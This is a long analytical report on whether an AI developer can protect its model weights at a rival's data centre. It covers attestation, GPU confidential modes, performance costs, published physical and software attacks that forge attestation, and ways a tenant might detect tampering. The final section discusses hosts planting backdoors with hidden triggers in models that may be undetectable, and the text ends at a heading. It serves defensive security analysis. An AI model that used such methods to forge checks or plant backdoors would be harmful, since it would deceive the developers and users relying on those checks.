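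Suppose a tenant rents a server with Intel processors and eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The tenant's encrypted weights are already in the host's storage, but the decryption key is on a server that the tenant controls elsewhere. The steps below simplify the Intel and Nvidia procedures that *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes.

1. The tenant's key server sends a fresh challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The reply has to contain this number, so the host can't reuse a reply that it recorded earlier from an honest machine.
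2. The machine replies with signed measurements. A measurement is a short fingerprint computed from software or settings, and it changes completely if even one byte changes. The processor signs a report on the software that the virtual machine loaded, and each GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine also includes a new public key, whose private half it keeps to itself.
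3. The tenant checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. This confirms that genuine Intel and Nvidia chips signed the reports. The tenant also checks that neither company has revoked the certificates, for instance because a chip's secret key leaked.
4. The tenant compares the measurements with its list of approved software. It computed the expected fingerprint of its own software when it built it, and Nvidia publishes reference values for each version of its driver and firmware. A GPU in developer mode, which exposes performance data, fails this check.
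5. If everything matches, the tenant encrypts the key to its weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The host can intercept the message but can't open it.

The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs through the encrypted link. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow responses to users. If the host restarts the machine with different software, the machine needs the key again, and the tenant withholds it.

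Attestation lets the tenant verify which software started, but not whether that software is safe. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. By default, a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its superuser, even after the machine has passed every check. They propose releasing keys only to an individual program that has itself passed attestation. A tenant that runs its own Kubernetes system faces less risk, but in a managed cloud service the administrator may work for the host.

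### Whom the tenant still has to trust

The tenant has to trust the chip makers most. Nvidia and the CPU maker, either Intel or AMD, issue the certificates and write the firmware, and Nvidia also supplies the reference values for its GPUs. A manufacturer that signed malicious firmware could defeat the whole procedure, but it would be taking a huge commercial risk because it sells the same chips to nearly every developer.

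Outsiders can't easily check the manufacturers' work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100's confidential mode from outside Nvidia. Most of it was closed, so they had to infer what its security processors do from patents and from the messages that pass between components. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. Independent experts have therefore examined part of the system, which gives some reassurance, but much less than a full inspection would.

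The tenant also has to trust its own employees, because a disloyal one who can change the list of approved software or take the key from the key server doesn't need to break the hardware. Where the key is kept matters too. If Anthropic kept the key to its weights in a host's ordinary cloud storage, it would be relying on that host again.

Finally, the tenant has to trust that the host will not mount an advanced physical attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design should resist "basic" physical attacks, such as attaching a listening device to the PCIe connection, but they exclude "sophisticated" ones. This exclusion matters a lot when the possible attacker owns the building. Laboratory researchers with physical access to the machine have already broken related protections.

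### What each generation of chips protects

Nvidia has extended the protected area with each generation. The table covers machines running in confidential mode, which the operator has to switch on.

| Part | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | In the protected area |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | In the protected area |
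| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | In the protected area |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Access-controlled, probably not encrypted | Protected; encryption not specified |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

GPUs need NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them, to share the work of a large model. Hopper's multi-GPU mode blocks other virtual machines from accessing the group of eight GPUs but leaves the data on the links between them readable. Blackwell encrypts those links, though software support came later than the hardware. The August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list only a single-GPU mode for the B200, but by 2026 several teams had run eight together.

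In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises that its latest generation of hardware will have a single protected area covering a whole rack, including the connections within it. That would suit the largest models much better, but the company describes the GPU memory there only as protected, which could mean encryption or access control.

Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM, the memory that holds the weights while the model runs. Hopper does not, because Nvidia considered memory sealed inside the chip's package to be out of reach of common probing tools. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the B100, a Blackwell chip, addresses this weakness, but they tested only H100s and gave no source for the statement. On the other side, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, wrote that both generations control access to HBM without encrypting it. Verma and Drean (2026) agree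 in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

Nvidia's documents support the second view but don't quite settle the matter. According to the release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package, encrypts the data it exchanges with them. The B200's entry contains no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but they don't list HBM encryption among Blackwell's features. Nvidia would have good reason to advertise encrypted HBM if the B200 had it. A tenant should therefore assume that its weights are unencrypted in the B200's HBM, protected by access controls that stop software but may not stop someone who can open the chip.

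These restrictions limit Anthropic's use of confidential computing at Colossus 1. Most of the chips there are H100s and H200s, which don't encrypt the links between GPUs. The release notes also restrict Hopper's multi-GPU mode to air-cooled servers, and xAI built much of Colossus 1 with liquid-cooled ones. The site's GB200s combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own Grace processor, but according to the white paper, confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor. Nvidia may have removed these restrictions since August 2025. But neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has said that any of the Memphis machines run in confidential mode, and it seems unlikely that all of them could.

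### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight B200s, first with confidential computing on and then with it off. With well-tuned software, turning it on reduced the output of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Those figures are for answers of 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%.

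Confidential mode slows communication but not the GPU's arithmetic. Each instruction that the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent 181 separate instructions for each step, a step took 2.4 times as long as normal. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the same instructions in advance and sent them as a single batch, the step took only 4% longer. Encrypting NVLink also slowed group exchanges between GPUs by about 10%.

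Confidential computing can greatly reduce a model's output if the software is poorly adapted to it. It cut the output of Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 34% to 39% on one B200 chip running the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. With modified software, a larger model on the same kind of chip usually lost about 1% or less.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports similar results for tuned software. A 397-billion-parameter model lost 1% to 7.5% of its output on a B300 server, depending on the load. The company advertises "98% of performance", which is near the best of these results.

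Earlier results on Hopper vary even more. In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4% to 8% for inference on a single H100. Schambach and colleagues later measured 35% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B on a single H200. Verma and Drean reported a loss of 8% for the same model on the same type of chip, and 1% for a model nearly nine times larger. Schambach and colleagues used short requests of 128 tokens, so fixed overhead took up a larger share of the running time, but differences in software probably contributed too.

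| Measured by | Hardware | Model and work | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), inference, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3 (8 billion), inference, standard software | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5 (397 billion), inference, tuned software | 1–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, inference, standard software | 30–48% |
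| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 (7 billion), inference | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), inference, short requests | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Two models (41 and 43 billion), training at 16-bit or mixed precision | 10–12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The 41-billion model, training at 8-bit precision | 19% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 (31 billion), fine-tuning | 18–32% |
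| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 (70 billion), fine-tuning | 21–30% |

Confidential computing slowed training more than it slows well-tuned inference in both studies that measured training. Asad and Grunseid summarise their result as a 10% to 13% increase in the time per step, but this leaves out their 8-bit run, in which each step took 24% longer. The table converts their step times into lost output for comparison with Verma and Drean's figures. Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They lost the most output when they adjusted only a small set of added parameters, because each step then involved less computation but nearly as much communication.

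Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, runs models in TEEs for customers, Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. The low figures are therefore a little less reliable, but Tinfoil's high training figures are more credible because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

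A 3% loss of output would be easy to justify for inference. Replacing that output would add about $1.1 billion a year, or 3%, to Anthropic's SpaceX bill, and reliable protection was worth up to 6% in the earlier illustration, which assumed a 2% annual chance of theft. A 35% loss would add about $20 billion a year, far above that limit. Even the lowest training loss in the table, 10%, would add 11%.

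### No measurement of large training runs

No public study seems to have measured confidential computing in a large training run across many machines. Every figure in the table was measured on a single server. Asad and Grunseid explicitly left out communication between servers, and there are good reasons to expect that communication to add the most overhead.

In a normal cluster, the network equipment can read and write GPU memory directly, using a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Nvidia lists this feature as incompatible with confidential mode on the H100 and B200, so the data has to pass through the CPU at each end and use the slow encrypted route. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which this cut the transfer rate from about 40 gigabytes per second to 3.

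As a rough illustration, a training run for a model with 70 billion parameters might have to send 140 gigabytes of corrections from one machine to another at each step. That would take 3.5 seconds at the normal rate and 47 seconds at the lower one. Engineers can compress the data or overlap the transfer with computation, so the real slowdown might be much smaller. But a frontier training run uses thousands of machines, and a developer would probably need to test the protection at that scale before accepting it.

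Very large models have a similar problem with inference. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model would not fit in one server, and the GPUs would have to exchange data across the network for every token. Vera Rubin's rack-sized protected area should solve this for inference, and direct encrypted connections to network equipment might eventually solve it for training.

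### Published designs and real deployments

In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, the paper on protecting models from machine operators that Habryka used in his argument against Anthropic. It describes a design meant to protect both users' requests and the developer's weights. Requests stay encrypted until they reach a TEE, a key service releases the weights only to a machine that has passed attestation, and the TEE runs only software from a trusted build process.

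Some AI chips have no confidential mode of their own. In a paper on design principles and risks, Anthropic and Pattern Labs suggest connecting these chips to a TEE on an ordinary processor. This is easier to deploy but gives weaker security, because the AI chip can't prove its own condition. The paper is not evidence that any of Anthropic's hosts had installed such a system for Claude.

Apple has used a related design, Private Cloud Compute, for its own AI features since 2024. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it. Apple publishes the fingerprints of that software in a public log, along with copies of the software for researchers to examine. The servers have no remote login for administrators and are designed to delete the user's data after answering. The system is meant to protect users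 from Apple's staff and from intruders, not to protect another company's model from Apple.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini on Google's own TPU chips inside protected areas, and a phone checks the servers by attestation before sending them data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. A tenant with a rival host worries about the same risk, that the host itself will decide to expose its data.

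Amazon's Nitro System, which is meant to keep Amazon's staff out of customers' data, covers far more machines because Amazon uses it throughout its modern cloud. Separate cards handle storage, networking and management, so the hypervisor on the main processor does very little. Customers can also create Nitro Enclaves, small isolated virtual machines without network access or permanent storage, and have Amazon's key service release secrets only to an enclave with the right measurements. These enclaves can't use AI chips, but in 2025 Amazon extended attestation to whole rented machines, including ones with GPUs or its own AI chips.

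Claude presumably benefits from Nitro when it runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. But Amazon designed the chips and signs the attestation, so the proof comes from the company the tenant would want to check. A tenant on Google's TPUs has the same problem. Google has not said whether it gives Anthropic the protection it built for Private AI Compute.

SpaceX, by contrast, buys its chips. If its machines ran in confidential mode, Anthropic would check certificates from Nvidia and from the processor's maker, neither of which runs the data centre. On this one point, SpaceX could offer Anthropic better protection than Amazon or Google can with their own chips. Microsoft could too. It has rented confidential virtual machines since 2024, but each has a single H100, which is far too small for a frontier model.

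No developer is publicly known to use confidential computing with independent attestation to protect a frontier model at a rival's site. The nearest example is Google's arrangement for running Gemini in customers' own data centres, announced in 2025, which uses Nvidia's confidential mode to protect both the customer's data and Google's model. This shows that a leading developer will trust the technology to protect valuable weights on someone else's premises. However, the customers include government agencies and businesses that don't build competing models, and they have less to gain from stealing a model than a rival does.

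Developers rarely publish their security arrangements, so they may be using such protection privately. Adoption elsewhere is still at an early stage. In a survey by the market researcher IDC and an industry association for confidential computing, cited by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations used the technology in production, 57% were testing it, and 84% reported difficulties with checking attestations. The survey did not single out AI developers, and the association has an interest in showing that demand is growing.

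### What confidential computing does not cover

Confidential computing hides the contents of a tenant's work, but the host may still be able to tell how busy the tenant is from power and network readings. The host can also slow the work down, for instance by giving the virtual machine less processor time. Confidential mode can make this harder to notice, because Nvidia disables detailed performance counters and some timing tools in that mode, which the tenant's engineers would normally use to find out why a machine is slow. Nvidia disables them because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing.

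Above all, confidential computing doesn't keep the service running. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude attacks in which the host cuts a tenant's network connection or disconnects the power, and Gu and colleagues note that a host can deny service at any time. If SpaceX switched off a machine in confidential mode, the GPU would lose its keys and SpaceX would have only encrypted files it couldn't read. Anthropic's weights would be safe, but its users would lose the service.

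## What laboratory tests found when the attacker holds the machine

A rival host owns the building and the machines and decides when technicians open them for repair. Makers of confidential hardware designed it mainly to stop attackers who control a server's software but never touch its circuits. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all promise that their protection holds even if an attacker takes over the operating system, as Goodin explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). But since autumn 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protection in Intel's and AMD's processors after getting brief physical access to a server.

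The researchers exploited a compromise in how these processors protect main memory, which sits on separate modules outside the processor. Intel's older protection for personal computers could cover only 512 megabytes, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). To protect as much as a terabyte on a server, Intel gave up some of the original guarantees. The processor still encrypts everything it stores in memory, but it can't check whether the contents are up to date. Identical data stored in the same location also always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognize when a value repeats.

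Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects a smaller area called an enclave. All three are meant to provide secrecy (the host can't read the data), integrity (the host can't change it unnoticed) and trustworthy attestation.

### Four attacks on server processors

Researchers disclosed three physical attacks in autumn 2025 and a fourth, DDRop, in September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of main memory.

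| Attack | Processors | Access assumed | What failed | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP; DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard, administrator control | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | No result reported |
| WireTap (2025) | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX; DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Secrecy and attestation | No result reported |
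| TEE.fail (2025) | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon with SGX and TDX; AMD Zen 5 with SEV-SNP; DDR5 | Physical access, control of the operating system | Secrecy on both; attestation on Intel | Affected |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel with TDX and SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP; DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the host's software | Integrity on both; secrecy and attestation on TDX | No result reported |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham carried out the Battering RAM attack with less than 50 euros' worth of hardware, according to KU Leuven. On Intel's processors, they could read an enclave's data and write their own data into it. On AMD's, they could plant a hidden backdoor in a protected virtual machine, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD had already issued firmware fixes for BadRAM, a related attack from December 2024, but Battering RAM bypassed them.

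WireTap, a paper from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, focused on breaking secrecy and obtained a key that SGX uses for attestation. It demonstrated the attack only on Intel machines with DDR4 memory, which DDR5 has mostly replaced in newer servers.

Chuang and colleagues then extended this work to DDR5. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. With such a key, they could sign reports for an unprotected machine, and a remote customer would accept them. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted secret signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this type. They did this work for less than $1,000, while an earlier study had put the cost of comparable work at about $170,000.

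TEE.fail is also the only one of the four with a reported effect on GPUs. Chuang and colleagues passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run AI work unprotected while passing the check for Nvidia's confidential mode. This is probably the most worrying result for an AI developer, because it relies on these attestations when deciding whether to release the key to its weights.

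De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, went further by changing the memory contents of a protected DDR5 machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. In TDX's default mode, the researchers read a victim's private memory without stopping the victim or changing its attestation status. A stronger optional mode prevents this, but even in that mode they could make their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

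A tenant renting TDX machines should insist on the stronger mode and still not rely on attestation alone. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre technicians, administrators and contractors among the people who could get the access their attack requires. A rival host employs or hires such people, and it already controls the host software.

### From the processor to the GPU

None of these researchers reported opening a GPU or reading its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But Nvidia's confidential mode requires a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. That virtual machine holds the tenant's code and data before they go to the GPU, and it can configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that compromising the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection as well.

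Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University also made the most detailed outside study of the GPU's own protection. They had no special access from Nvidia and used a standard server with AMD processors and eight H100s. They could test only one GPU at a time because the multi-GPU mode did not work on their machine.

The researchers first inferred what each of the GPU's security processors does. They then followed the startup process, including how the GPU creates its keys, blocks outside access to its controls and produces its attestation report. Finally, they tested whether data stayed protected on each route between the CPU and the GPU.

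According to a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and only one of the GPU's security processors can use that key. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on a shared secret at startup and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues found that data crosses between them by many routes, each with its own format and safeguards, because Nvidia added the protection to an existing design that had to keep working with older software. More routes mean more places where a mistake could expose data. The researchers also proposed fixes.

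Nvidia has published the source code of its main GPU driver and its attestation tools, but most of the confidential mode is in closed firmware. This has left outsiders unsure of even basic facts, such as which security processor handles attestation. Nvidia named one in a 2023 talk, but a different one is described in its patents. Gu and colleagues don't think the difference matters for security, since both processors are inside the trusted area. But outsiders who can't establish which component signs the attestation reports are unlikely to find a subtle error in how it signs them.

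Intel has allowed closer inspection of TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel during 2025. This is better evidence than a study from outside, although Google is a large cloud host with an interest in selling confidential computing. Daniel Moghimi, one of the reviewers, later helped develop DDRop. A cooperative review can therefore improve a design and still leave it open to physical attacks that the manufacturer never set out to stop.

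On Blackwell servers, the host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs. With B300 chips, a tenant can check that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the connections are healthy. It can't yet verify which software manages the switches or how the host has configured them, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). Blackwell encrypts the links, which should keep the data secret anyway.

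### What the chip makers will and won't fix

Intel and AMD responded to the three attacks of 2025 by pointing out that they had never promised to stop a physical attacker. Intel acknowledged in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research applied to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and to the Xeon 6, but left its policy on physical attacks unchanged. AMD ruled out a fix because it had not promised to stop physical attacks, both in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its bulletin on Battering RAM.

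After Battering RAM, Intel also recommended an additional encryption feature on some of its Xeons and told customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek. A tenant can't physically protect machines at a rival's site, because the host controls access to them.

Nvidia's response is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia learned of TEE.fail in June 2025, acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. Nvidia's white paper already excluded sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU, but TEE.fail did not require one because it attacked the processor and borrowed a genuine GPU's report.

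The manufacturers' position is reasonable for many customers. A hospital that rents protected machines from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest administrator, and it can expect the cloud company to guard the building. Intel and AMD also published the limits of their protection before the attacks appeared.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. His objection is strongest when the host is a competitor. Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in blockchain-based services, which use confidential computing so that users don't have to trust whoever runs the machines. They advised that customers "must ensure they trust their cloud", but a tenant that fully trusted its rival would have much less need for confidential computing.

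AMD does sometimes fix weaknesses that attackers exploit through physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) disclosed that someone with physical access could run their own code on the security processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD considered this out of scope too, but had begun releasing firmware fixes in November 2025. It had also fixed BadRAM, while advising customers to follow "physical security best practices".

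The difference seems to be partly practical, because firmware can correct a faulty check but can't replace the circuits that encrypt memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change those circuits in its current processors, and the researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Other researchers agree that the remedy is new hardware. A tenant renting today's machines will therefore probably be exposed to this weakness for as long as it uses them.

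A host may not need to open the machine. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers in April 2026 disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack that let a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. AMD treated this as a defect and lists the fixes in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software-only attack, which extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD processors. In September a third, *Mior* (2026), again let the host access protected memory and forge reports.

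Software flaws like these are easier for a tenant to handle, because the manufacturer accepts responsibility for them and the tenant can refuse to release its keys to a machine with old firmware. But the tenant is exposed until someone discovers the flaw and the manufacturer fixes it. If an attacker has already extracted a machine's signing secret, the tenant may also be unable to trust that machine's report that it has the latest firmware.

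Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX and to add post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The new cryptography would strengthen the signatures that attestation relies on but would not by itself protect the memory modules. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect attestation.

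### Guarding the machines

If the hardware can't resist someone who opens the server, a tenant has to control who opens it. Some ways to do this are routine in other settings, but most depend on the host's cooperation.

| Measure | Where it stands | Difficulty at a rival's site |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks and cameras | Standard at large data centres | They answer to the host |
| Sealed servers that reveal tampering | Apple uses them for its own AI service | Someone the tenant trusts must seal and inspect them |
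| Lists of approved processors or locations | Several blockchain services are adopting them | The approved location belongs to the rival |
| An organisation's endorsement of each machine | Proposed by researchers | The endorser must be independent of the host |
| Tenant's own staff on site | Common where customers own the servers; no public example at a rival AI host | The host has to admit them and let them watch repairs |
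| Tenant-owned machines in a locked area | Common in commercial data centres; no public example at a rival AI host | The host still controls the building and power |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected from physical attacks, since an attacker has to reach a server to alter it. This protects against outsiders and most of the host's employees, but the guards would let in a technician sent by the host's leadership.

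Location checks help less at a rival's site than elsewhere. Attestation normally proves what software a machine runs, not where it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a particular connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the customer to a compromised machine. Confirming that a server is in Memphis would rule out a diversion to another city, but SpaceX already has physical control of Anthropic's servers in Memphis.

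A list of individual processors is more useful. If the tenant recorded each processor's identity when it first inspected the server, it could refuse to send keys to any other machine, even one with a convincing report. The list would not show whether someone had later altered a listed server.

Sealing the servers addresses that problem. Apple takes high-resolution photographs of the components in its Private Cloud Compute servers, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. It inspects the servers again at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. A tenant could ask for the same at a rival's site and have its own engineers or an independent firm apply the seals.

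Maintenance makes this hard at scale. The roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 would fill 25,000 servers of eight GPUs each. If each server needed a technician once a year, there would be nearly 70 visits a day, and an extra one would not look unusual. Spot checks would also miss most isolated tampering. A tenant that opened 1% of the servers at random would have a 1% chance of finding a single altered machine, and would have to open half of them for an even chance.

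Tenant staff could instead supervise every repair. At 70 visits a day this would be expensive, but a company paying billions of dollars a month could probably afford it. Owning the machines would give the tenant even more control, because its own technicians could do the repairs and it could choose the parts, but this would take longer than renting chips the host has already installed.

Manufacturers are beginning to build tamper resistance into some chips. In November 2026, AMD announced protection against physical attacks from the back of the silicon (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*). But this appears to be for its Versal line, whose circuits customers can reconfigure for specialised equipment, not for the processors in AI servers.

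### From one server to a guarded cluster

The published attacks worked on servers that the researchers controlled, usually one at a time. The researchers could prepare as long as they liked, and a crash did little harm. At a working data centre, a failed attempt might interrupt the tenant's service or show up in the tenant's error records. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the theft of a frontier model from a group of protected GPUs, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

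Scale protects a tenant better against sabotage of training than against weight theft. An experiment on one server shows little about how hard it would be to disrupt a training run across thousands, but a thief needs only one of the thousands of identical copies of the model at an inference site. The laboratory results are also less relevant to outsiders, whom guards can keep away from the machines, than to the company that employs the guards.

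The lack of a published attack on the GPU's own memory is only weak reassurance. Gu and colleagues warn that opening the chip's package to reach the HBM would risk destroying the GPU. But few university laboratories can afford to destroy H100s, whereas a host with 200,000 of them could spare several. DDR5 servers also had no published attack of this kind until October 2025, and less than a year later they had two.

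## Whether a tenant could tell that its model had been tampered with

A host could tamper with its tenant's work by slowing it down, lowering the quality of the model or its answers, or planting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a signal called a trigger. A tenant would soon notice slow work but could rarely prove what caused it. It can detect poor answers fairly reliably if it has a good copy of the model for comparison. Backdoors are the hardest to find, and computer scientists have proved that no practical test can find them in some kinds of model.

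### Slow work and ordinary breakdowns

Large training runs often break down. In 2024 Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), as quoted in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day, and that faulty hardware caused 78% of them.

Two extra failures in a day would be hard to notice, because if failures occur independently at Meta's average rate, about one day in four will have ten or more by chance. A longer campaign would be easier to detect, but only if the tenant knows how many failures to expect. One extra failure a day would raise the 54-day total from 419 to 473, while chance alone would usually change it by no more than about 40.

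Failure rates vary too much between clusters for a tenant to be sure that a high rate means sabotage. Meta's run had 0.47 interruptions a day for every 1,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, a rate of 0.61. Figures in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) imply a rate of only 0.29 for a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server. The engineers on that job had worked on specific kinds of failure and quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs. If a tenant moved to a new site and its failures doubled, the cause could be sabotage, older chips or less experienced technicians.

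Causing extra breakdowns is also a poor way to slow a rival. Meta spent more than 90% of its run on useful training, so each breakdown wasted at most about 19 minutes on average. Two more a day would have delayed the work by less than 3%. To waste another 10% of the run, a saboteur would have had to roughly double the number of breakdowns, which would probably have prompted an investigation.

*MCCL* (2026) explains that a part that slows down is harder to find than one that stops. A slow part can also do more damage, because it may hold up thousands of other chips at every step until someone replaces it. Even the well-run job on 32,000 GPUs lost 3% to 5% of its time, so losing a further 2%, or less than two days of a 90-day run, might not look suspicious.

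The tenant can narrow down the cause of a slowdown by running the same test program on different machines and at different sites. If one server is slow wherever the work comes from, that server is probably faulty. If the whole site is slow, the power or network records may explain why, but the host keeps those records. Even a confirmed fault in a switch or a power setting does not show whether someone caused it on purpose.

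A tenant may not need to know the motive behind a slowdown. It can measure the speed, and its contract can guarantee a minimum speed, with a refund if the host misses it. Inference is easier to monitor than training because many groups of chips do the same job separately, so the tenant can compare them with each other and with similar chips at its other hosts.

### Wrong results without an error message

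Chips sometimes calculate a wrong number without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It can get past the error-correcting codes that protect memory, remain unnoticed for a long time and make the finished model worse, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed it for six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google estimated it happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

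These errors take a lot of work to trace even when the developer controls the machines. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. ByteDance's monitoring system recorded 5,948 failures without an explicit error in three months on 9,600 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, the system found them by watching for fivefold jumps in the training measurements, and the errors were already affecting the model by then. Smaller errors could easily go undetected.

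If tampering made a new model slightly worse, the developer might never know, because it would have no untampered version to compare it with. Developers can predict a large model's performance from smaller ones, but if the model fell modestly short of the prediction, the data or the design could also be the cause. A host more careful than the ByteDance intern could limit the damage to a shortfall of that size.

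A finished model is easier to check because the tenant can run a copy elsewhere, but problems can still go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's own inference service that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely next token, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code. Ordinary test questions are not sensitive enough to find such problems easily. A tenant would need about 6,400 questions to detect a fall from 80% to 79% correct with reasonable confidence.

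Memory faults can do much more obvious damage. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused faults in an Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU with error correction turned off. A single changed bit cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. In August 2026, researchers disclosed GPUThor, a related attack that worked on workstation GPUs even with error correction on, according to a security notice from the research-computing consortium OSG (2026).

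These results apply to GPUs with GDDR6 memory. EGI, a European research-computing federation, says that data-centre chips such as the H100 and B200 use HBM instead and are not affected. CyberInsider notes that Nvidia reported no such faults in the HBM2e devices tested, but HBM2e is an older type than the H100's memory. A tenant would also almost immediately notice an accuracy loss as large as the one in GPUHammer.

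### What the undetectability theorem proves

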